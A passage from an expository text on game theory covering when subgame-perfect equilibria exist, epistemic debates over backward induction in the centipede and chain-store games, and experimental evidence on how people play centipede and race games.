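As long as r is above 0, players 1 and 2 expect payoffs of 1.5a₁ and 1.5a₂, so each wants to choose a high number. But if both choose 1, r is 0 and x is certain to be 0. No matter how players 3 and 4 break the tie, at least one of players 1 and 2 gets no more than 1.

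Suppose player 1 has chosen 1. Player 2 can get almost 1.5 by choosing a number just under 1, so player 2 has a best choice only if choosing 1 brings at least 1.5. Players 3 and 4 can break the tie so that it does, but player 1 then gets only 1. Player 1 would do better by choosing a number slightly below 1, and the closer that number is to 1, the better, so no tie-breaking rule gives both players a best choice.

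He and Sun repair the game by widening the range of x by ε at each end and making players 3 and 4 indifferent whenever x is within ε of 0. Players 1 and 2 can now both choose 1. Players 3 and 4 use the draw of x in place of the coin, favoring player 1 if x is negative and player 2 otherwise, so players 1 and 2 each expect 1.5.

He and Sun generally require chance moves to be atomless, meaning that no single result has positive probability. They prove that a continuous game with simultaneous moves has a subgame-perfect equilibrium if an atomless chance move accompanies each stage. If players move one at a time, some stages can have no chance move, and the equilibrium can be in pure strategies. The chance moves that do occur can then be either atomless or, like dice and coins, have results from a fixed finite list. Luttmer and Mariotti's game violates the condition only when both players choose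 1, but that is enough to leave it without a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

Public randomization can add equilibrium payoffs as well as restore existence. In Dean's game, where two players want to match on B or S, the equilibrium payoffs are (3, 1), (1, 3) and (3/4, 3/4), and a public coin adds (2, 2). But if both players see the day's temperature before they choose, they can already reach (2, 2) by picking B on days warmer than the median and S on other days. Barelli and Duggan (2021), in *Subgame-perfect equilibrium in games with almost perfect information*, proved more generally that if nature's moves are atomless, any equilibrium that uses public signals has a counterpart without them that gives every player the same payoff. Public signals then only make the analysis more convenient, whereas adding one to a game without such moves may change the prediction.

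### Games without a last period

Fudenberg and Levine proved in 1983 that an endless game with finitely many actions in each period has a subgame-perfect equilibrium if it is continuous at infinity. We can construct one from finite games:

1. Cut the game off after T periods, fix what the players do from then on, and solve the finite game that remains.
2. Use the solution as a plan for the endless game. Nobody can gain more by deviating than the periods after T can add, which is negligible if T is large.
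3. Let T grow. Because the players have finitely many actions at each history, we can pick out a sequence of these plans whose probabilities converge at every history. The limit leaves no gain from deviating.

This construction finds one equilibrium but can miss others. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium of every finite version, so the limit is also mutual defection. To find the cooperative equilibria, the analyst has to let players in the finite games accept slightly less than their best payoff, as in Radner's model, and reduce the allowed shortfall to zero as T grows.

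Without continuity at infinity, even a small game may have no subgame-perfect equilibrium. Eilon Solan and Nicolas Vieille published an example in 2003, and the following game on a graph has the same problem. Player 1 controls vertex A and player 2 controls vertex B. When the token is at a player's vertex, that player can stop the game or move the token to the other vertex.

| What happens | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
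| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 stops | −1 | 2 |
| Player 2 stops | −2 | 1 |
| Nobody ever stops | 0 | 0 |

If player 2 never stopped from some point on, player 1 would not stop either, and player 2 would then prefer to stop. So player 2 must plan to stop again and again. But player 1 would stop just before each planned stop, to lose 1 instead of 2. Player 2 can therefore always get 2 by waiting and has no reason ever to stop.

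The game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium even if the players randomize. In equilibrium, the game must be certain to end, because player 2 can always secure 1 by stopping. Player 2 must also never stop, because player 1 can always secure −1. But if player 2 never stops, player 1 prefers to continue forever. If player 1 always stops and player 2 always continues, their strategies form a weak subgame-perfect equilibrium, because player 1 can gain only by deviating forever.

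### Games without a first period

*Games with infinite past* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and Solan, 2025) models rivalries so old that nobody can say when they began as games with a last period but no first one. Every history is infinitely long, but only finitely many moves remain, so backward induction solves every subgame. However, the resulting strategies may not describe any possible play.

Suppose a single player chooses 0 or 1 in each period of a game with no first period, and wins if at least one choice is 0. The strategy "play 0 if every earlier choice was 1, and otherwise play 1" is optimal after every history, but no sequence of choices follows it. A sequence of all 1s breaks the rule in every period. If a sequence contains a 0 that follows the rule, every earlier choice must have been 1, but then the rule also required a 0 one period earlier.

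Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues therefore define an equilibrium as a set of strategies together with a play that follows them. They prove that one exists if payoffs are continuous, which means the distant past matters very little, and if a similar condition holds for who moves when. To prove this, they find the plays that are consistent with equilibrium from some period onward, move that period further and further back, and show that at least one play always remains.

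In two-player games where one side wins and the other loses, whether an equilibrium exists depends on how complicated the set of winning plays is. Donald Martin proved in 1975 that ordinary endless games have an equilibrium whenever this set belongs to a very large family called the Borel sets. In games with an infinite past, an equilibrium always exists for sets at the two simplest levels of this family, but may not exist for sets at the third.

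### What to check before solving

An analyst can usually settle whether an equilibrium exists by checking a few conditions in order:

1. Check whether the game is finite. If it is, an equilibrium exists.
2. Check that the sets of actions contain their limits, that no option appears suddenly, and that payoffs don't jump. They do jump when firms compete on price with identical products, because the slightly cheaper firm wins every customer.
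3. If the game has no last period, check that payoffs from the distant future matter less and less.
4. Check whether players ever move simultaneously. If they don't and there are no chance moves, Harris's theorem applies.
5. If there are chance moves, check that their range can never shrink to a point.
6. If players move simultaneously in more than one stage, look for atomless chance moves. If there are none, either add a public signal or find an equilibrium directly.

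A game can fail these checks and still have a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The repeated duopoly has a continuum of actions, simultaneous moves and no chance moves, but it is a subgame-perfect equilibrium for each firm to produce 4 units in every period.

### Deciding which payoffs are possible

In computer science, the constrained existence problem is to decide whether a game has an equilibrium that gives each player a payoff within a given range. Knowing that an equilibrium exists doesn't settle this. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2025) determines how hard the problem is for several kinds of payoff.

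The problem is NP-complete for both subgame-perfect and weak subgame-perfect equilibria in mean-payoff games, where players care about their long-run average reward. It is also NP-complete for subgame-perfect equilibria in parity games, where each player wins or loses according to which vertices the token visits infinitely often.

Discounting makes it easy to prove that an equilibrium exists, but it may make this question harder. Brice shows that for discounted games the question is at least as hard as a problem that was unsolved when he wrote. That problem is to decide, given two possible payoffs per period, a discount factor and a target, whether some sequence of those payoffs has a discounted sum exactly equal to the target.

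Suppose the payoffs are 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.4. No sequence of payoffs can total 0.8, because sequences that start with 0 total at most 2/3 and those that start with 1 total at least 1. A computer can rule out any impossible target this way by looking far enough ahead, but if the target is possible, the search may never end. Brice found that the constrained existence problem for discounted games has the same limitation. If no suitable equilibrium exists, a search will eventually confirm this, but it may run forever if one does.

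In energy games, each move charges or drains the players' batteries, and a player wins if their battery never runs out. Whether a suitable equilibrium exists is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly for every energy game. For Nash equilibria, a search will find a suitable equilibrium if there is one. It is not known whether such a search exists for subgame-perfect equilibria.

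The problem is also undecidable when players can randomize and aim to maximize their expected payoffs, even if they receive payoffs only at the end of the game. It is NP-complete if every player is either extremely averse to risk or extremely attracted to it, and can be solved efficiently if all are extremely attracted to it.

The lack of an equilibrium can also mislead engineers who use game theory to verify a system. They may want to show that a program works correctly against every rational response, meaning every subgame-perfect equilibrium among the other players. If the program leaves the others in a game with no such equilibrium, like the one with vertices A and B, it passes automatically because there are no rational responses to check. Brice therefore requires the program to work against responses that are as close to subgame perfect as possible. For mean-payoff games, a computer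 could check this requirement quickly if it had a fast method for solving NP-complete problems.

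## Whether rational players must follow backward induction

In a finite game of perfect information without ties, backward induction gives exactly one solution. Theorists still disagree about whether players who are rational, and who know this about each other, must follow it, a debate that began with two games.

### The chain store and the centipede

Selten described the first game in 1978, in *The Chain Store Paradox*. A chain store has branches in 20 towns and faces a different potential entrant in each, one town after another. Everyone sees what happened in the earlier towns. We use the payoffs from the entry game, which have the same structure as Selten's. In each town, the store gets 4 if the entrant stays out, 2 if it accommodates an entrant and 1 if it fights. The entrant gets 0, 2 or −1 in the same three cases.

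In the last town the store has nobody left to deter, so it would accommodate an entrant, and the entrant therefore comes in. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier town, as in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, so all 20 entrants come in and the store earns 40. But if the store fought the first three entrants and this deterred the other 17, it would earn 3 from the first three towns and 68 from the rest, for a total of 71. Selten accepted the proof, but wrote that in the store's place he would fight the early entrants anyway and expected this to work.

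Robert Rosenthal introduced the second game, now known as the centipede, in 1981. Two players take turns, and each can stop the game or continue. Apt and Simon give a version with six moves:

| Move | Player to move | Payoffs if this player stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Player 1 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | Player 2 | 0, 2 |
| 3 | Player 1 | 3, 1 |
| 4 | Player 2 | 2, 4 |
| 5 | Player 1 | 5, 3 |
| 6 | Player 2 | 4, 6 |
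| Nobody stops | | 6, 5 |

At move 6, player 2 prefers 6 to 5 and stops. Player 1 therefore prefers to stop at move 5, for 5 instead of 4. At every earlier move, the player likewise gains 1 by stopping just before the other does. So player 1 stops at once and the payoffs are (1, 0), although both players would get at least 5 by continuing to the end. Most people in experiments continue for a while. Player 1 also stops at once in every Nash equilibrium, so the result does not depend on ruling out empty threats.

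### What a surprising move reveals

Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, calls the players Ann and Bob. In his version with three moves, the payoffs are:

| What happens | Ann gets | Bob gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann stops | 2 | 1 |
| Ann continues, Bob stops | 1 | 4 |
| Both continue, then Ann stops | 4 | 3 |
| Both continue, then Ann continues again | 3 | 6 |

Ann would stop at the third move, so Bob would stop at the second, so Ann stops at the first. But Bob moves only if Ann has continued, which by this reasoning a rational Ann never does. As Pacuit and Roy point out in lecture slides on a similar game, Bob must then conclude either that Ann doubts his rationality or that she has made an irrational move. It is then unclear why he should still rely on her to choose rationally at the third move.

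If Bob thinks Ann will continue again with probability q, he expects 3 + 3q from continuing and 4 from stopping, so he continues if q is above 1/3. If Ann thinks Bob will continue with probability above 1/3, she does better to continue at the start.

Binmore argued in 1987 that rational players would not necessarily use their backward-induction strategies after a deviation. In the chain-store game, for example, an entrant in town 20 who has seen the store fight 19 times should, under backward induction, still expect accommodation.

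*Epistemic Game Theory* (Dekel and Siniscalchi 2015) retells Philip Reny's version, which starts with players who hold all the standard beliefs. Bob is certain that Ann is rational and will stop at once, because she expects him to stop. If she continues instead, he changes his mind about her rationality and expects her to continue again, so he plans to continue too. If Ann foresees this, she continues, Bob continues, and she then stops with a payoff of 4. Both players have made the best choice given their beliefs at the time, and before play began each was certain that the other was rational.

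### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1995), in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*, proved that if rationality is common knowledge in a game of perfect information, play reaches the backward-induction outcome. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

In Aumann's model, each possible state of the world specifies a complete strategy for every player. Each player knows their own strategy but may be unable to tell some states apart. Aumann counts a player as rational if, at every position where the player might move, there is no other strategy that the player knows would give a higher payoff from there on. This includes positions that the player knows play will never reach.

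For the three-move centipede, the proof runs as follows:

1. Ann knows her own strategy. If it told her to continue at the third move, she would know that stopping there gives 4 instead of 3. A rational Ann's strategy is therefore to stop there.
2. Bob knows that Ann is rational, so he knows this part of her strategy. If his own strategy were to continue, he would know that stopping gives 4 instead of 3. He therefore plans to stop.
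3. Ann knows that Bob is rational and knows what he knows about her, so she knows his plan. She stops at the first move.

In longer games without ties, the same argument applies to the last decisions first and then to earlier ones. Capretta verified the theorem with the proof checker Coq in *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality*, so the dispute is about its assumptions.

The argument depends mainly on the second step. Bob knows about Ann's third move before play begins. Under the definition, whether his plan is rational depends on that knowledge, even though the plan takes effect only after Ann has surprised him. Balkenborg and Winter, in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, found that each player only has to know that the players will be rational at later decisions. Bob can therefore think Ann's first move was foolish, as long as he remains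 sure she will make her next one rationally.

### Results when players can change their minds

Robert Stalnaker judged each plan by what the player would believe when it came time to move. A game in which Ann and Bob always receive the same payoff shows the difference. Ann moves first and can stop, which gives each player 2. If she continues, Bob can stop, which gives each player 1. If he also continues, Ann can either stop, which gives each player 0, or continue, which gives each player 3. By backward induction, both players continue at every move.

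Now suppose Ann plans to stop at her first move and continue at her second, while Bob plans to stop. Ann knows Bob's plan, so she does best to stop, which gives her 2 instead of 1. If she continued anyway, against her own interest, Bob could conclude that she is erratic and likely to stop next time, so stopping would be best for him too. All of this can be common knowledge, yet both players get 2 instead of 3.

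Aumann's definition makes Bob irrational in this example, because he knows from the start that Ann's strategy is to continue at her second move. Joseph Halpern showed that Aumann's and Stalnaker's results do not contradict each other. As Apt and Simon explain, Halpern added a rule to Aumann's model that picks, for each position, the nearest state in which play reaches it. Stalnaker requires a player to be rational in that state, where the player may know less about the others.

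Elchanan Ben-Porath worked out which strategies players might use if they are certain of each other's rationality at the start but can revise their beliefs freely after a surprise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* explains that in simultaneous-move games, common belief in rationality allows an analyst to delete strictly dominated strategies repeatedly. A strategy is strictly dominated if another one, possibly randomized, is better whatever the others do. Ben-Porath proved that in games of perfect information without ties, the analyst can precede these repeated deletions with one stronger round, which removes any strategy that is never better than some alternative and is sometimes worse.

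In the three-move centipede, the first round removes Ann's plan to continue twice, because continuing once and then stopping is never worse and is better if Bob continues. Nothing else is removed, because Bob's plan to continue does as well as stopping if Ann stops at once, so no other plan strictly dominates it. We can therefore exclude only the result in which everyone continues. In the six-move version, play can run as far as the fifth move, where player 1 stops with a payoff of 5.

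In *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, Dekel and Gul consider common certainty of rationality the most natural assumption. On their view, this assumption alone does not justify backward induction.

Unlike knowledge in Aumann's sense, however, certainty can be mistaken, as it is in Reny's story, where Bob is certain that Ann will stop and is wrong. Aumann's 1998 paper proves that if players have common knowledge at the start that everyone will choose rationally at the positions play actually reaches, the centipede ends at once. If the longest play consistent with this knowledge ended later than the first move, the player who moves just before the end would know that play goes no further, and would do better to stop instead of continuing. This proof needs no assumption about unreached positions, but it works only for the centipede and games like it, and common knowledge of rationality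 along the path does not imply backward induction in general.

Binmore, who had disputed Aumann's claim, later argued in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012) that it can be justified if "knowledge" is suitably reinterpreted.

### Forward induction

Bob can still consider Ann rational. She may have continued because she expects him to continue, after which she would stop and collect 4. Inferring intentions from past moves in this way is called forward induction, a term Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens introduced in 1986.

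In *An Epistemic Characterisation of Extensive Form Rationalisability*, Battigalli and Siniscalchi made the idea precise using strong belief. To strongly believe something is to remain certain of it after every history consistent with it. They assume that everyone is rational, that everyone strongly believes this, that everyone strongly believes both of these things, and so on. Players thus credit each other with as much sophistication as the observed moves allow, which theorists call the best rationalization principle. *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle* (2025) connects a similar principle to a cautious form of strong belief.

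In the three-move centipede, if Ann expects Bob to continue, it is rational for her to continue once and then stop. If she does continue, Bob must therefore explain her move this way and expect her to stop at the third move, so he stops at the second. Ann foresees this and stops immediately. This forward reasoning leads to the backward-induction outcome here and in every other game of perfect information without ties.

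The players' plans can still differ from those of backward induction. The following payoffs illustrate a point that Dekel and Siniscalchi make with a game of Reny's:

| Move | Player to move | Payoffs if this player stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Player 1 | 4, 0 |
| 2 | Player 2 | 1, 3 |
| 3 | Player 1 | 3, 1 |
| 4 | Player 2 | 2, 5 |
| Nobody stops | | 6, 4 |

By backward induction, each player would stop at every move. But if player 1 gives up 4 by continuing at move 1, player 1 can do better only by also continuing at move 3. So if player 1 continues, player 2 expects player 1 to continue again at move 3, and plans to continue at move 2 and stop at move 4, which gives player 2 5 instead of the 3 from stopping at move 2. Player 1 foresees this and stops at move 1, as under backward induction.

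Forward induction can also rule out some subgame-perfect equilibria when players move simultaneously. In Dean's game above, player 1 can opt out and get 2, or enter and get 3 if both players choose B or 1 if both choose S. Entering and then choosing S yields at most 1, which is less than opting out, so player 2, seeing entry, should expect B and choose B too. Player 1 therefore enters, which rules out the equilibria in which player 1 opts out. This argument fails if both players assume that player 1 would never expect player 2 to choose B. Player 2 then has no rational explanation for entry and may choose S.

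Trembling-hand perfection treats surprising moves as accidents instead. Battigalli and De Vito (2021) separate what a player intends from what the player does, so that Bob can regard Ann's move as a slip. They prove that backward induction follows if players plan optimally, expect each other to carry out their plans from then on, and hold these beliefs in common. So in the centipede game, Bob stops whether he thinks Ann's move was a clever plan or a slip, and continues only if he takes it as evidence that she will act against her interests again.

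Theorists are still proposing other ways to treat beliefs after unexpected moves. Ruling out unreasonable beliefs can eliminate sequential equilibria, but under the concept in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (2026) it can only add equilibria. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) drops the assumption that rationality is common knowledge and lets players influence each other's knowledge by choosing what to reveal.

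### Seven's historical equilibrium

Seven goes further in redefining a deviation. In a historical equilibrium, each player chooses a complete plan and weights that make certain combinations of both players' actions more or less likely. A player considering another plan holds the other player's baseline probabilities and weights fixed and recalculates the probabilities of all combinations.

In Seven's three-move centipede, player 1 gets 2 by stopping at once. The later endings pay (0, 3), (4, 1) and (3, 5). Each player can multiply the weight on "player 2 continues and player 1 continues again" by up to 2. In one equilibrium both choose 2, so the weight on this combination rises fourfold. The baseline probability of continuing is 2/3 for player 2 and 1/5 for player 1's last move. After the weights, the relative frequencies are:

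| | Player 1 would stop at the last move | Player 1 would continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Player 2 stops** | 4 | 1 |
| **Player 2 continues** | 8 | 8 |

Player 2 therefore continues 16 times out of 21, and player 1 then continues half the time. Player 1 expects 8/3, more than the 2 from stopping at once, and player 2 expects 3. Stopping at once is also a historical equilibrium of this game. It is the only historical equilibrium outcome in centipedes where the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount and backward induction strictly favors stopping at every move.

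At the last move, player 1 would gain 1 by stopping instead of continuing. Seven's concept doesn't count this as a profitable deviation, because a change in player 1's plan also changes the chance that player 2 continues. But player 2 has already moved by then. Dekel and Gul trace several paradoxes of rationality to a similar step. One is the argument that a player should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma because a similar opponent will then do the same. Historical equilibrium is more convincing if something ties the players' actions together in advance. Its predictions also depend on how strong those ties can be. In another of Seven's examples, players continue only if the combined factor exceeds 5, but the limit of 2 per player caps it at 4.

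### Reputation from a small doubt

In 1982, David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson gave a different reply in three papers, which they wrote in various combinations. They kept the players rational but made them uncertain about their opponents. Suppose entrants think the chain store is tough, meaning that it always fights, with probability p, and is otherwise an ordinary store with the payoffs above. A fight then no longer contradicts what entrants believed, and they can update p by Bayes' rule.

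An entrant stays out if the chance of a fight is at least 2/3. If p is 1/2 and only one town is left, the entrant comes in, because an ordinary store will accommodate. With two towns left, the result changes:

1. An ordinary store can't always fight in the first of the two towns. The last entrant would then learn nothing from a fight and would come in, so the store would have fought for nothing.
2. Nor can it always accommodate. A fight would then prove that the store was tough and keep the last entrant out. Fighting would bring 1 + 4 = 5 instead of 2 + 2 = 4.
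3. In equilibrium, an ordinary store fights half the time. Overall, the first entrant faces a fight with probability 3/4 and stays out.
4. If the first entrant came in anyway and met a fight, the last entrant would raise p to 2/3 and be indifferent. This entrant stays out half the time, so an ordinary store expects 1 + 3 = 4 from fighting, the same as from accommodating.

With two towns left, the first entrant stays out whenever p is at least 4/9. Each additional town multiplies the required probability by 2/3:

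| Towns left, including the current one | Lowest p that keeps the entrant out |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 66.7 percent |
| 2 | 44.4 percent |
| 5 | 13.2 percent |
| 10 | 1.7 percent |
| 12 | 0.8 percent |
| 20 | 0.03 percent |

If p is 1 percent, the first nine of 20 entrants stay out, and an ordinary store expects to earn 58 instead of 40. With 100 towns, the first 89 stay out. In both cases entry can occur only in the last 11 towns, because the length of this final phase depends on p, not on the number of towns. The store needs its reputation because accommodating a single entrant would show that it is ordinary, and every later entrant would then come in.

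Entrants don't know which type of store they face, so most of the store's moves do not begin subgames. The solution is therefore a sequential equilibrium. The four economists also applied the idea to the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. They assumed a small chance that a player uses tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Rational players then cooperate in all but a limited number of rounds, however long the game is.

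These predictions depend on which unusual type the players think an opponent might be. Fudenberg and Maskin proved in their 1986 folk-theorem paper that an analyst can support almost any feasible payoffs above the minmax in a long enough finite game by choosing that type. If the rare chain store always accommodated instead of always fighting, an ordinary store would gain nothing by imitating it, and all 20 entrants would enter.

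## Comparing the predictions with how people play

A player who continues in the centipede game may have failed to reason back from the end, may care what the other player earns, or may doubt that the other player will stop. These explanations predict the same move in the centipede game but different moves elsewhere, so experimenters change the game, the opponent or the instructions until some of the explanations no longer apply. Which explanation is right matters to an analyst because each requires a different correction to the subgame-perfect prediction.

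### A pile of money that doubles

McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, ran the first centipede experiment. Stopping gave a player the larger part of a pile of money, and continuing, or passing, doubled the pile. One version had four moves and another had six. Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, later used a six-move version with these payoffs:

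| Move | Player to move | Payoffs if this player stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Player 1 | $4, $1 |
| 2 | Player 2 | $2, $8 |
| 3 | Player 1 | $16, $4 |
| 4 | Player 2 | $8, $32 |
| 5 | Player 1 | $64, $16 |
| 6 | Player 2 | $32, $128 |
| Nobody stops | | $256, $64 |

In the centipede game, backward induction predicts that player 1 will stop at once. According to Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola (2016), in *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games*, this happened in only 37 of McKelvey and Palfrey's 662 games, or 5.6 percent. Most games ended in the middle or later, and 23 went to the end.

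These players may have reasoned correctly. Suppose a player can take an amount x now. If the player passes and the opponent takes, the player gets x/2. If the opponent also passes, the player can take 4x. When the opponent passes with probability q, passing is better than taking if (1 − q)/2 + 4q > 1, or q > 1/7. At every move except the last, a selfish player should therefore pass if the opponent has more than about a 14 percent chance of passing.

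McKelvey and Palfrey explained their results by assuming a small chance that an opponent is an altruist who always passes. Selfish players then sometimes pass early on to look like altruists, much as the ordinary chain store fights to look tough, and stop more often as the pile grows. An altruist share of 5 percent fitted the data, once they also allowed for errors in what players did and believed.

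In 1996, Mark Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey tested this explanation with a centipede game in which the total stayed the same at every move, so passing no longer increased the amount to be shared. In early rounds, fewer than half of the games ended at the first move, but players stopped sooner as they gained experience. The experimenters found no sign of people who always passed, and the altruist model did not fit the data.

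### Chess players in the centipede and the race to 100

Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field centipedes*, gave the doubling game to highly ranked chess players, who routinely reason backward. Of these players, 69 percent stopped at the first move, including all 26 grandmasters who had the chance. The working-paper version, *Field Centipedes*, reports that in a laboratory part with ten repetitions, chess players facing each other soon began stopping at the first move, while students facing other students did not. Students and chess players matched together stopped immediately ten times as often as students matched with each other.

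Palacios-Huerta and Volij concluded that play depends on players' beliefs about their opponents' rationality. Facing a chess player could hardly have improved the students' own reasoning. But the students may have expected chess players to be less generous than other students, which would also be a good reason to stop.

Levitt and colleagues repeated the field experiment at two American tournaments in 2008 and got nearly the opposite result. Player 1 stopped at once in 3.9 percent of 102 games, and none of the 16 grandmasters who moved first did so.

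The same pairs also played the race to 100, with $10 for the winner and nothing for the loser. Generosity and doubt about the opponent hardly matter here, because there is no larger total to share and a player in a winning position can win whatever the opponent does. Levitt and colleagues counted a race as solved from the point where one player reached a winning total and then made no mistakes. When players could add 1 to 9 at each turn, they solved 57 percent of races at the first opportunity, the total of 10. When they could add 1 to 10, they solved only 13 percent at the first opportunity, and nearly two-thirds of races remained unsolved until 78 or later.

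So skill at backward reasoning does not carry over easily even between two almost identical games. The winning totals are easy to notice in the easier race (10, 20, 30 and so on) but not in the harder one (1, 12, 23 and so on). Pairs who had played the easier race first did better in the harder one, solving it by the total of 12 in nearly 30 percent of cases, about twice as often as the others.

Of the fifteen players who made no mistakes in either race, ten moved first in the centipede game, and none of them stopped at once. Inability to reason backward therefore can't explain why these ten continued. Doubt about what the opponent will do can't explain all the passing either, because the player at the sixth move makes the last decision. Yet 37 percent of the players who reached that move passed, giving up $64 so that the other player would get $256 instead of $32. Some of them probably wanted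 to repay an opponent who had passed three times.

The reason two groups of chess players behaved so differently is still unclear. In *Checkmate*, each pair played several games, but the players did not know this in advance. Those who began with the centipede game stopped at the first move even less often (1.9 percent). Levitt and colleagues point out that tournament players often cooperate, for instance by agreeing on a draw or on how to split prize money. One grandmaster said of his anonymous opponent, "this man is my friend. I can trust him."

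Two equally skilled groups could settle into opposite habits, one passing and the other stopping, because they expect different play from their opponents. In Levitt and colleagues' experiment, players who passed at the first move earned $44.85 on average, so anyone who foresaw how the others would play was right to pass. But a player who expected opponents to stop more than six times out of seven would have been right to stop.

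### Limited foresight and weak opponents

Rampal (2020), in *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices*, studied whether skilled players adjust to an opponent's weakness when generosity can't explain the adjustment. Two players take turns removing one, two or three items from a box of nine, and whoever removes the last item loses. The second mover can always win by removing 4 − *a* items each time the first mover removes *a*.

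Before play, both players say whether they want to move first or second, and a random draw decides whose wish counts. Winning as the second mover pays 200 units, winning as the first mover pays 500, and losing pays 50. Choosing to go first is a gamble that the opponent will make a mistake, and it has the higher expected payoff if the probability of a mistake is above 1/3.

Rampal let 74 people practice for 12 rounds and then mixed them with 80 newcomers. The experienced players usually chose to go second against each other, but they chose to go first significantly more often against newcomers. In a second experiment, they learned only whether the opponent had won a similar game against a computer, and they again risked going first more often against opponents who had lost. This supports Palacios-Huerta and Volij's view that people respond to how well they think an opponent reasons.

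The newcomers made fewer mistakes as the box emptied. Rampal explains this with limited foresight, meaning that a player can evaluate only the next few moves. A model in which players differ in foresight and are unsure how far ahead their opponents can see fitted the choices better than the other behavioral models he tried.

People learn to look further ahead with experience, though slowly. Brosig-Koch, Heinrich and Helbach, in *Exploring the capability to reason backwards*, had people aged 6 to 23 play race games against a computer and found that performance improved with age. In one earlier study they summarize, players seemed to start reasoning backward only after losing. In another, practice on a race to 6 improved play in a race to 21. Among 1,000 trainee truck drivers, those who scored higher on an intelligence test did better in a race game.

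People also depart from the subgame-perfect prediction when the stakes are high. *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues, 2022) studies over 40 years of the American game show *The Price Is Right*. Contestants spin a wheel in turn, and each decides whether to spin a second time and risk going over the limit. Many seem to have thought only about beating the next contestant and ignored the one after that.

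In games that depend only on calculation, an analyst should therefore count the steps of reasoning that remain. Backward induction predicts play well one or two steps from the end, or when the players have practiced that very game. Otherwise, an analyst should expect mistakes and allow for skilled players exploiting them.

### Sorting players into types

Iriberri and colleagues tried to measure how common each explanation is. They had 151 people choose when they would stop in each of 16 six-move centipedes. Participants saw no results until the end, so they could not learn from one game to the next. The games differed in how the total changed over the moves. Among those in the role of player 1, 4 percent planned to stop at once in the doubling game, compared with 64 percent in a game where the total shrank with each move.

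The researchers then estimated which mixture of types best explained each person's choices across all the games. Two of the types need explaining.

**Level-k players** think through a fixed number of steps of other players' reasoning. An imagined level-0 player picks each plan with equal probability. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player the best response to level 1, and so on. In the table above, player 1 has four plans: stop at the first, second or third turn, or never stop. Against a level-0 opponent, these plans earn an average of $4, $12.50, $34.50 and $74.50, so a level-1 player 1 never stops. A level-1 player 2 stops at move 6. A level-2 player 1 foresees this and stops at move 5, so a level-3 player 2 stops at move 4. Stopping at the first turn looks best only to a player who thinks through many levels.

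**Quantal-response players** make errors, but are less likely to make errors that lower their expected payoff more. In the usual formula, an action whose expected payoff is d lower than another's is e^(−λd) times as likely to be chosen, so a larger λ means fewer errors. Players also expect others to make the same kind of errors. In the doubling game, these errors can easily raise the chance that an opponent passes above 1/7, which makes passing worthwhile.

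About 10 percent of the participants followed the subgame-perfect plan, around 60 percent were level-k players and just under 30 percent were quantal-response players. Almost none were altruists or people who dislike inequality. When the researchers allowed for milder forms of altruism and inequality aversion, 14 percent fell into these groups, but they behaved almost exactly like selfish subgame-perfect players.

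The estimates describe behavior less precisely than readers might assume from the percentages. In the simplest version of the model, people classed as level 1 made the predicted choice only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for someone choosing at random.

In a 2016 review of centipede experiments, Eva Krockow, Andrew Colman and Briony Pulford instead considered concern for others the most powerful explanation of why people continue. The disagreement may come partly from the games. In most experiments, the total payoff grew as play continued, so generosity, doubt and error all favored passing, while Iriberri and colleagues chose games that could distinguish these explanations. But people who choose complete plans for 16 games without ever seeing a partner's move have no kindness to repay, unlike the chess players who passed at the sixth move.

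The way experimenters collect choices also affects how people play. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, had the same people play six centipede games in three ways: move by move, by specifying an action for every possible turn, and by choosing a single stopping point, as in Iriberri and colleagues' experiment. Standard theory predicts the same results for all three methods. People stopped later when they chose a single stopping point, while the other two methods gave similar results in five of the six games.

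Level-k thinking can explain this. A level-0 player stops at the first turn with probability 1/2 when deciding move by move, but with probability 1/4 when choosing among three stopping points and "never". Someone who expects a level-0 opponent will therefore continue longer when each player makes a single choice. Hu and colleagues found that a model of this kind with quantal-response errors fitted best. Since the single-choice method encourages late stopping, an analyst should not apply its results directly to people who move in turn. However, Iriberri and colleagues found that choices in their two standard games resembled those in earlier studies.

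Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues (September 2026) compared two six-move centipede games in *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour*. The total payoff grew by equal steps in both. If nobody stopped, the players got nothing in one version and split the total equally in the other. In both versions, the subgame-perfect outcome is to stop at the first move. When the final payoff was nothing, most games stopped early, typically at the second or third move. With the equal split, many games stopped at the first move, but many others reached the end. The equal split raised the chance of reaching the end by about 24 percentage points.

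People who continued also gave more to others in a separate task, which supports an explanation based on generosity. Scores on a test of careful thinking did not predict how people played. However, Saponara and colleagues' model fits the results only if players value the other's payoff at 0.1 of their own in one version and 0.4 in the other. The prospect of a fair end presumably didn't make people four times as generous. It also gave selfish players a reason to expect others to pass, and some of those who continued did score as selfish in the separate task.

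To predict play in a centipede game, an analyst can start by calculating how likely the other player must be to pass for passing to be worthwhile. If that probability is as low as 1/7, the game will probably run for several moves, even among selfish and skilled players. The subgame-perfect prediction is more reliable when the total payoff shrinks as play continues, or when it stays constant and the players are experienced.

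### Bargaining over a shrinking pie

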